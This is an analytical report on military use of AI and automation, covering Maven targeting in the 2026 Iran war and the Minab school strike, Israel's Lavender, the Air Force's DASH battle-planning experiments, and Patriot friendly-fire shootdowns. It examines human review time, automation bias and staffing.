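In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year, no-bid contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, according to the contract database HigherGov. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected many more military users over the next four years.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every American regional command was already using it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

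Counts of Maven's users vary. Tom's Hardware reports that it had more than 20,000 active users in 2025, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 at that time. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2025 that it had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a news report on LexisNexis. He may have counted everyone with an account rather than only active users. CSIS estimates about 80,000 users for 2026 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

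The contract ceiling averages $255 million a year over five years. At an illustrative $150,000 per person, Maven would have to save 1,700 posts across the armed forces to pay for itself. One cell would be enough if it really saved 1,980. The fiscal 2027 request equals the cost of about 15,000 posts, but it also covers a second system and probably some one-off development work. The Palantir contract, by contrast, excludes the cost of the people who maintain the data.

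Maven also depends on suppliers that can leave or that the government can exclude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said he couldn't easily switch to another model, because connecting one to classified networks takes a lot of work. Somebody also has to check that the replacement gives officers equally reliable answers.

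### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was the first large war in which US forces relied on Maven. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day on average, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan.

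It is unclear how much of this pace was due to software. CSIS describes the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said the opening was double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. If CSIS and Cooper were counting roughly the same thing, forces without Maven had managed half as much 23 years earlier. The number of aircraft and missiles, which software doesn't increase, also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day.

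Cooper has said that AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he has not given a time per target. The first day's average of one strike every 86 seconds doesn't mean that officers spent 86 seconds on each, because planners had worked on Iranian targets for years. But they reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. People familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry into a strike that hit a school told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

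Some of the gains in speed were in tasks other than choosing targets. The head of Air Force special operations said that AI cut the time to get a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Warnings are the strongest case for the software, because a late one is useless to a pilot and a false one usually does little harm.

Officials insist that people made the decisions. Cooper said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir also says that people select and approve every target.

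O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list had been "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Finding targets ten times as fast brings ten times the benefit only if the later targets matter as much as the first.

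### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk missile. By late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so the account below comes mainly from unnamed officials.

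The fullest account is Bloomberg's, which draws on more than two dozen current and former officials and is relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and satellite images from the next year show a football field. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a military site in 2026, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

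Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The two positions are compatible, since the company had not promised to check the data and the staff assumed that the system did. This is a form of automation bias in which users trust software to do a task that nobody assigned to it.

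CNN's sources gave a different account, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats. They said that the military's target development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency". In Bloomberg's account, people relied on software for a warning that never came. That problem calls for better software, but better software wouldn't solve the problem of people ignoring warnings.

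People who might have caught the mistake had also lost their jobs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school. The rules didn't require it, and a reviewer might still have missed the mistake. None of the officials said that Maven had replaced these people. At $150,000 each, keeping the nine posts at CENTCOM would have cost $1.35 million a year, about half of 1 per cent of the yearly ceiling on Palantir's contract.

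Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that targets planned in advance differ from those that appear during an emergency. A mobile launcher may drive away while an officer deliberates, but the school had stood there for almost a decade, so the haste was partly a choice. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission, and the United States had still not formally accepted responsibility.

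### The dispute over Israel's Lavender

Israel had used software to recommend targets before the United States did so on this scale. Brennan names two Israeli systems: Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings, and Lavender, which lists people.

The best-known account of the Lavender system is *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the Gaza war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew from a sample that about one in ten markings was wrong.

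At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were errors. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so that figure isn't a count of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

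The two sides agree that a person approved each target but disagree about what that person did before approving it. Outsiders can't settle the question without records of how long each review took and how often the reviewer rejected a target. The same kind of records would be just as useful for judging Maven.

### When approval stops being control

The US Army wants Maven to help its units make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to select or dismiss a target. With 20 people on duty, that leaves 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all have to review the target, each gets 24 seconds.

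Suppose instead that a careful review of each decision takes one person half an hour. A thousand decisions an hour would then occupy 500 people at any moment, and filling 500 seats around the clock takes about 2,450 people, more than the 2,000 Maven has supposedly made unnecessary. If nine in ten decisions are obvious dismissals that take almost no time, the staff needed falls to 245. Either way, most of the saving in a cell of 20 depends on how briefly its members look at each target.

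More reviewers don't help if they all rely on the same information. Suppose two people each miss one error in ten. If they work from separate sources, they will both miss about one in 100. If both read the same outdated database, the second person will probably accept whatever the first accepted. At Minab, staff at several stages were highly confident that the site was military, but their agreement was weak evidence because they all relied on the same old classification.

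A little training may not protect people from trusting software too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified military aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to officers in a war. But it is a reason to worry about giving tens of thousands of new users access to the software after only a short course.

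Defenders of the software reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare every target with recent images, which no staff could do by hand. It could make each strike less likely to go wrong, but the total number of mistakes can still rise. If software cuts the error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but raises the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, the errors go from two to ten.

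Evidence that AI has made strikes safer is hard to find. Shabibi analysed early American use of AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on the subject, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them. He thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

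After Minab, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. This is probably the most useful thing Maven could do for civilians, but someone has to investigate each flag. If the feature flagged 50 of 1,000 targets a day and each took two hours to investigate, the military would need about 20 more people.

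## Battle planning by software: the US Air Force's DASH experiments

Maven helps officers choose targets, but someone still has to work out how to attack them. In the US Air Force, air battle managers do much of this work. They sit at screens on the ground or in radar aircraft and direct other aircraft during a battle. In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to see whether software could draft their plans. In the third experiment, software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best system's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people.

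If those figures held in a real war, planning staffs could be much smaller. But the figures come from press releases and interviews, and the Air Force has explained little about how it arrived at them.

### Why people can't list every plan

A course of action is a plan stating which forces do what, when and by which route. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that finding everything needed for a hard task is slow. Such a task may need two aircraft carrying different weapons, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link.

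The number of possible plans grows quickly. A planner with six fighters, two types of weapon, three routes, four tankers and five take-off times has 6 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 720 ways to attack one target. With three targets, and a different fighter for each, the number becomes:

$$(6 \times 5 \times 4) \times (2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5)^3 = 207{,}360{,}000$$

A person looking at one plan a second without sleep would need more than six years to see them all. Experienced planners instead think of a few plans like those they already know, and they can miss a better one. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a crewed surveillance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

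Most of the 207 million plans are useless, because a fighter would run out of fuel or two aircraft would need the same tanker at once. Software can discard these by calculation and score the rest. The Air Force has kept the companies in DASH anonymous and hasn't described their methods, but it has described the decisions they had to automate. Its Transformational Model divides command into 52 decisions, and the 2025 experiments covered three. For an enemy radar, for example, the first decision is what anyone could do about it, such as bombing or jamming it. The second is which aircraft and weapons best suit each action. The third is which tankers, escorts and other support the attack needs, and when.

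Some of the tools used large language models, according to the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*. The Army is experimenting with a similar tool, COA-GPT, which it hopes will cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. A language model can write a plan from written orders without examining every combination. The plan may read well even if the aircraft lacks the fuel to carry it out, so other software or a person has to check the arithmetic.

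### Three experiments in Las Vegas

Each experiment lasted two weeks. Battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools while programmers watched. The programmers then wrote software to help, and the battle managers tried it in similar scenarios and told them what to change.

Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force wing that hosts the experiments, reported the results of the first experiment in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and of the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The official figures for the second are in a Department of War press release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

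| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | List possible actions | Choose weapons for a target | Build a full course of action |
| Software teams | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
| Battle managers | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Speed | People decided seven times as fast with software | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 for people |
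| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times more options than people alone | No figure published |
| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors on a par with people's | 97% viable for the best system, 48% for people |

In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Air Force hasn't said how many of the 300 differed enough to give a commander a new choice, since moving a take-off by one minute is enough to make a new plan.

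The speed figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project for the Space Force, said people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and software took eight seconds to produce ten. From those figures, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the software produced recommendations 16 times as fast as people did. At that ratio, if the software took ten seconds, people needed less than three minutes. The two officers may have timed different parts of the work.

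For manpower, the useful measure is how long a person and the software together take to reach a decision. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is based on this measure, but part of it probably came from practice. The battle managers worked without the software first, so they knew the type of problem better by the second run. The Air Force could remove this effect by having half the crews start with the software.

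The software's mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force hadn't supplied any weather data. He added that a person would have considered the weather automatically.

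Ohlund said that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Of every 1,000 recommendations, about 300 were invalid, and one fault accounted for at least 200 of them. This is encouraging because programmers can repair a single fault easily, but it also means that the software's errors come in batches. If a program ignores cloud, every plan that needs a clear sky fails together, and having 300 alternatives may not help. The 90 per cent figure is also an estimate of how a repaired program would have done on problems the programmers had already seen. A different battle could expose another missing factor and lower the share again.

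### The best system against tired people

DASH 3 had harder problems, from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons to be careful with the results. Most participants knew air operations but not the naval, space and electronic tasks in the scenario. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages of new documents to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.

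The software received the same documents, but the company with the best system had reformatted all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written orders into a form its program could use. The comparison of one minute with 19 leaves out that work. In a war, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the documents changed.

Stress is a fair part of the test, since war is stressful and pressure doesn't make software lose track of details. The unfamiliar work is a bigger problem, because the 48 per cent comes from people doing a job they hadn't trained for. They may do much better at their normal work. In DASH 2, where software and people made errors at about the same rate, one company's program still got about 70 per cent right.

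The Air Force also compared the best of seven systems with people in general, rather than with the best crew. Picking the best system after the scores are in rewards luck as well as skill. If each plan simply passed or failed, a score that rounds to 97 per cent requires at least 29 plans. If the Air Force marked only 29 plans from each system, and each system had an 85 per cent chance of getting any plan right, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one system scored 97 per cent or more. But 85 per cent is far above the 48 per cent that people scored, so luck could explain only part of the gap. The Air Force can also reply that it would buy the best system, not the average one, which is reasonable if the same system wins again on new problems.

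Henley doesn't give the number of plans, the other systems' scores or the definition of "viable". She also doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Judges who know may favour the software's plans because they look complete, or mark them down out of distrust. The Air Force appears not to have published a full report that answers these questions.

DASH 3 tested planning around weather only in a limited way, because the simulator couldn't fully include it. Organisers instead announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. However, a plan with no invented facts can still assign a sensor that works poorly in cloud.

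Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save 7 per cent of that. To save much more, the Air Force has to speed up the other 12 steps.

### Seventeen hours to check one hour's plans

Claude expects that, for the foreseeable future, a person will have to check that every plan is viable. Checking 6,000 plans at ten seconds each, which is hardly enough time to notice a subtle error, would take one person nearly 17 hours. To keep up with software that produced this many plans every hour, the Air Force would need 17 reviewers on duty at all times, which would take a staff of about 83.

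By Claude's figures, people working alone would need 16 minutes per problem, or five hours and 20 minutes for all 20. Checking every plan would therefore take three times as long as planning without the software.

No commander would review every plan. The DASH 2 programs ranked their recommendations by fit with the commander's intent, so that a person could look at just the top few. Reviewing the best three plans for each of the 20 problems takes ten minutes at ten seconds per plan, or two hours at a more careful two minutes. But the software then decides which plans people see. To rank them, it has to turn an instruction such as "destroy the radar but protect the tankers" into numbers. A small change in those numbers could move a good plan from third place to thirtieth, and nobody would look at it.

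Filtering hands less judgement to the software. Officers write rules, such as "no infrared weapons in cloud", and the software deletes every plan that breaks one. Anybody can read the rules and argue about them. But officers can write rules only for problems they have thought of, and a badly written rule will make the software delete good plans without anyone noticing.

Another option is to check a random sample. At ten seconds each, a reviewer can check 100 of the 6,000 plans in about 17 minutes. If 30 per cent of the plans are bad, the sample will contain about 30 bad ones, a clear warning to stop using the software. But a fault that affects one plan in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. Sampling is a good way to judge the software, but the plan the commander picks is probably not in the sample, so somebody still has to check it in full.

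The commander could also let the software choose a plan and send out the orders itself, within limits such as a maximum number of aircraft or a no-attack zone around a town. Nobody would then review the plan before the orders went out. People would still control the goal and the limits, and they could stop the attack if they noticed a mistake in time.

Air Force officers say they don't want that. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Finney said a human would always make the final decision, and Ohlund described a "human on the loop" as someone who makes some final decisions after the computer has produced, prioritised and sequenced all the recommendations. By the usual definition that person is still in the loop, because the software waits for approval. But they choose from a short list that the software generated, and automation bias makes the first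 option hard to reject.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of buying the Air Force's command software, preferred to keep the tasks narrow. People then have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can catch a bad one, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This is sensible, but keeping tasks narrow gives up much of what the Air Force wants from the software. DASH used problems that mix aircraft, ships, satellites and cyber attacks because Ohlund expects future wars to mix them. Few battle managers know all of these fields, and Mucheberger said he wasn't trained to make full use of other services' equipment. A battle manager like him would gain the most from the software's suggestions but be the least able to check them. He might still catch bad plans, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. The Air Force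 could test this by planting faulty plans among good ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Whether any planners lose their posts

The Air Force combined the three functions in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH (the M stands for "multi"). About 100 people took part, according to Ekonomim. One company's software listed the possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the courses of action. Government software called an orchestrator passed data between them.

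Errors can accumulate in a chain like this. If each program is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right 73 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent each, the figure is 91 per cent. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no figure for how many of the plans were valid.

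The best evidence on workload from MASH is one officer's account. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could complete five or six with the software (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team had also had a week's practice by then, and Sochia didn't say how carefully they checked each answer.

In September 2026 the Air Force announced the results of another DASH experiment, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew and the rules for using force changed during the battle. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that officers said they intended to move successful tools to the classified networks that units use in war, but she gives no date for the move and no figures for speed or accuracy. In January, Ohlund had said that none of the DASH 3 tools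 was ready for planning staffs to use.

The Air Force has not announced any past or planned cuts to planning posts because of DASH. Ohlund said the tools could not replace human planners on their own. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the goal as an artificial staff officer that drafts plans for people to decide on. Major General Michele Edmondson, who is responsible for the Air Force's communications and cyber systems, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service needed more people with the right skills and that its new career field for data analysts was still very small.

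If Sochia's figures hold up, a commander with six crews could plan the same number of attacks with one or two, or keep all six and plan several times as many. The officers running DASH seem to have the second option in mind, since they talk about faster decisions and more options. Battle managers also direct aircraft in the air, and faster planning does not remove the need for people to do that.

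The number of posts software could save depends mostly on how long people spend checking its plans. Twenty problems an hour, at 16 minutes each, would keep six planners busy, and staffing six seats around the clock takes about 29 people. With software, reviewing the top three plans for each problem at two minutes a plan would need two seats, or about ten people. That would free 19 posts, though some would go to people who prepare the data and maintain the software. At five minutes a plan, the review would need five seats, or about 25 people, and would free only four or five posts. Dahm's forecast that people would become the weakest component fits this case well, because once software writes the plans, human review limits the speed of planning.

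## Air and missile defence: when the operator has only seconds to intervene

An officer who doubts an attack plan can usually take another five minutes to check it, but one defending an airfield against a ballistic missile can't, because the missile would land first. The US Army's main defence against such missiles is the Patriot, which 18 countries operate, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. It can fire by itself while people watch. In 2003 American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

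### How a battery decides to fire

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer uses its flight path and other features to classify it as a type of target, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew in the control station also consider information from other sources and apply the rules on when they may shoot. They can still abort the interceptor after launch.

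*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) distinguishes Patriot's two modes by what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode the battery doesn't fire, because an operator "in the loop" has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator "on the loop" stops it.

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, mostly for the US Army. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 war with Iraq because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. Scientists disputed how many missiles Patriot had stopped, but the Army was confident in the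 automatic mode after the war.

### A time budget for one engagement

The time a person has to decide depends on how far away the radar detects the target, how fast the target approaches and how long the interceptor takes to reach it:

$$\text{decision time} = \frac{\text{detection range}}{\text{closing speed}} - \text{interceptor flight time}$$

Detection range here means the distance from where the radar first detects the target to where the interceptor must hit it. Suppose that distance is 90 kilometres and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the intercept point. The speeds below are illustrative.

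| Target | Speed (metres per second) | Time until it reaches the intercept point | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 1,500 | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Anti-radiation missile | 900 | 100 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Aircraft | 250 | 360 seconds | 340 seconds |

If the computer takes 15 seconds of that time to track and classify the ballistic missile, the operator has 25 seconds left. If five missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot, that leaves five seconds per missile. Hawley accepts that a mass attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who distrust the machine and hold it back could be overwhelmed.

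Better sensors can give operators more time to decide. If the radar detects the ballistic missile 180 kilometres away instead of 90, the operator has 85 seconds instead of 25. Doubling the range more than triples the decision time because the computer and the interceptor take no longer than before. An army that wants more human control can therefore gain some by using a better radar or data from radars farther forward.

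### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

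Several things had gone wrong at once. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have, so a descending aircraft could meet the criteria. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see which aircraft were flying where in the wider area.

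The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the board thought the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

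DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation concluded the crew had fired on the Tornado in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules. The British board found that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, while the board called them fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, since the board also criticised the training for teaching crews to recognise generic threats instead of false alarms.

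### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher. This put a person back in the loop, using a control designed for another purpose.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the fight at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, found no missile there and hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning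 to his aircraft carrier.

Official findings about this case are less complete. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the published summary didn't explain why. In Hawley's account, the crew shot at a track that matched no real object and may never have known that the F/A-18 was there. If he is right, looking more carefully at the jet couldn't have prevented the accident, because the crew needed to doubt the track itself.

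An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. US Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

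US batteries made only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The error rate was still low, at two mistaken shots in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. When real targets are so rare, many of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false. To reduce the expected number of mistaken shots in such a war from two to 0.1, the Army would need an error rate of one in 410,000 flights.

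The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The board also wanted operators to have more control over what a battery did. The largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

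After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in war, went further and forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order protected pilots, but getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley therefore thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the order was never tested against one.

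### Less to do, more to know

Hawley's main argument is that automation increases the training crews need. Patriot's developers assumed the opposite, and after 1991 the Army shortened training and put less experienced people in the control stations. Someone who operates a system by hand needs to know the procedure, but someone who supervises an automatic one needs to know how it produces its results, when those results are likely to be wrong and what to do in the seconds that remain.

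The job also gives operators little chance to learn this. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The long wait also encourages automation bias, because the automation is usually right. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training didn't cover this. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

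Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether events proved him right. But the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and control.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long people trained for similar work:

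| Job | Minimum time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | about 8 months |
| US Army enlisted Patriot operator | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

The American Patriot figures are expert estimates, and the longer times include periods of useful work in a unit. Research on expertise suggested about two years of full-time practice for a job of this kind. The comparison shows that other organisations thought the work needed far more preparation, but it doesn't prove that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes.

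Longer training can cancel much of the saving from a smaller crew. Suppose an army has two seats that it must staff around the clock, with 4.9 qualified people for each. Training takes eight months, and people then do the job for two years before moving on. For every three qualified people, the army needs one more in training, so the two seats take about 13 people. Now suppose automation removes one seat, but the remaining operator needs 31 months of training:

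$$4.9 \times \left(1 + \frac{31}{24}\right) \approx 11.2$$

The army has closed half the seats but cut the number of people by only 14 per cent, not counting any extra instructors. American air traffic control trainees have about two instructors each during four months of initial schooling. The reduction in people rises to 29 per cent if they stay in the job for four years, because the army then trains replacements half as often. Hawley complained that the Army's normal practice of moving people between jobs prevents Patriot crews from becoming truly proficient. This practice also makes thorough training more expensive than it needs to be.

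### What the Army changed

In Hawley's view, the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classification.

The Army no longer thought that two people in a van could run an engagement safely, so it also tested a new battalion-level fire coordination centre. The centre was meant to give decision-makers a better picture of the sky, and it was a move away from smaller crews. During the 2006 test of the centre and new software, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still far too common. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

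In 2017 Hawley still thought training was too short. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with somebody at the controls. The Army may have improved since then, but the wider problem remains. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 a week after the ship's group entered the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many causes, some of them systemic.

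### Golden Dome and the price of thirty seconds

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan to defend the whole United States against missiles. It includes interceptors in orbit that would strike a long-range missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The missile is easy to see then and hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys. But the boost phase lasts only about three minutes for a solid-fuel missile and somewhat longer for a liquid-fuel one.

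Suppose a missile's boost phase lasts 180 seconds and satellites need the first 60 to detect the missile and work out its path. That leaves 120 seconds to intercept it. An interceptor that averages four kilometres a second can reach a missile 480 kilometres away if it launches at once, but only 360 kilometres away if a person takes 30 seconds to decide.

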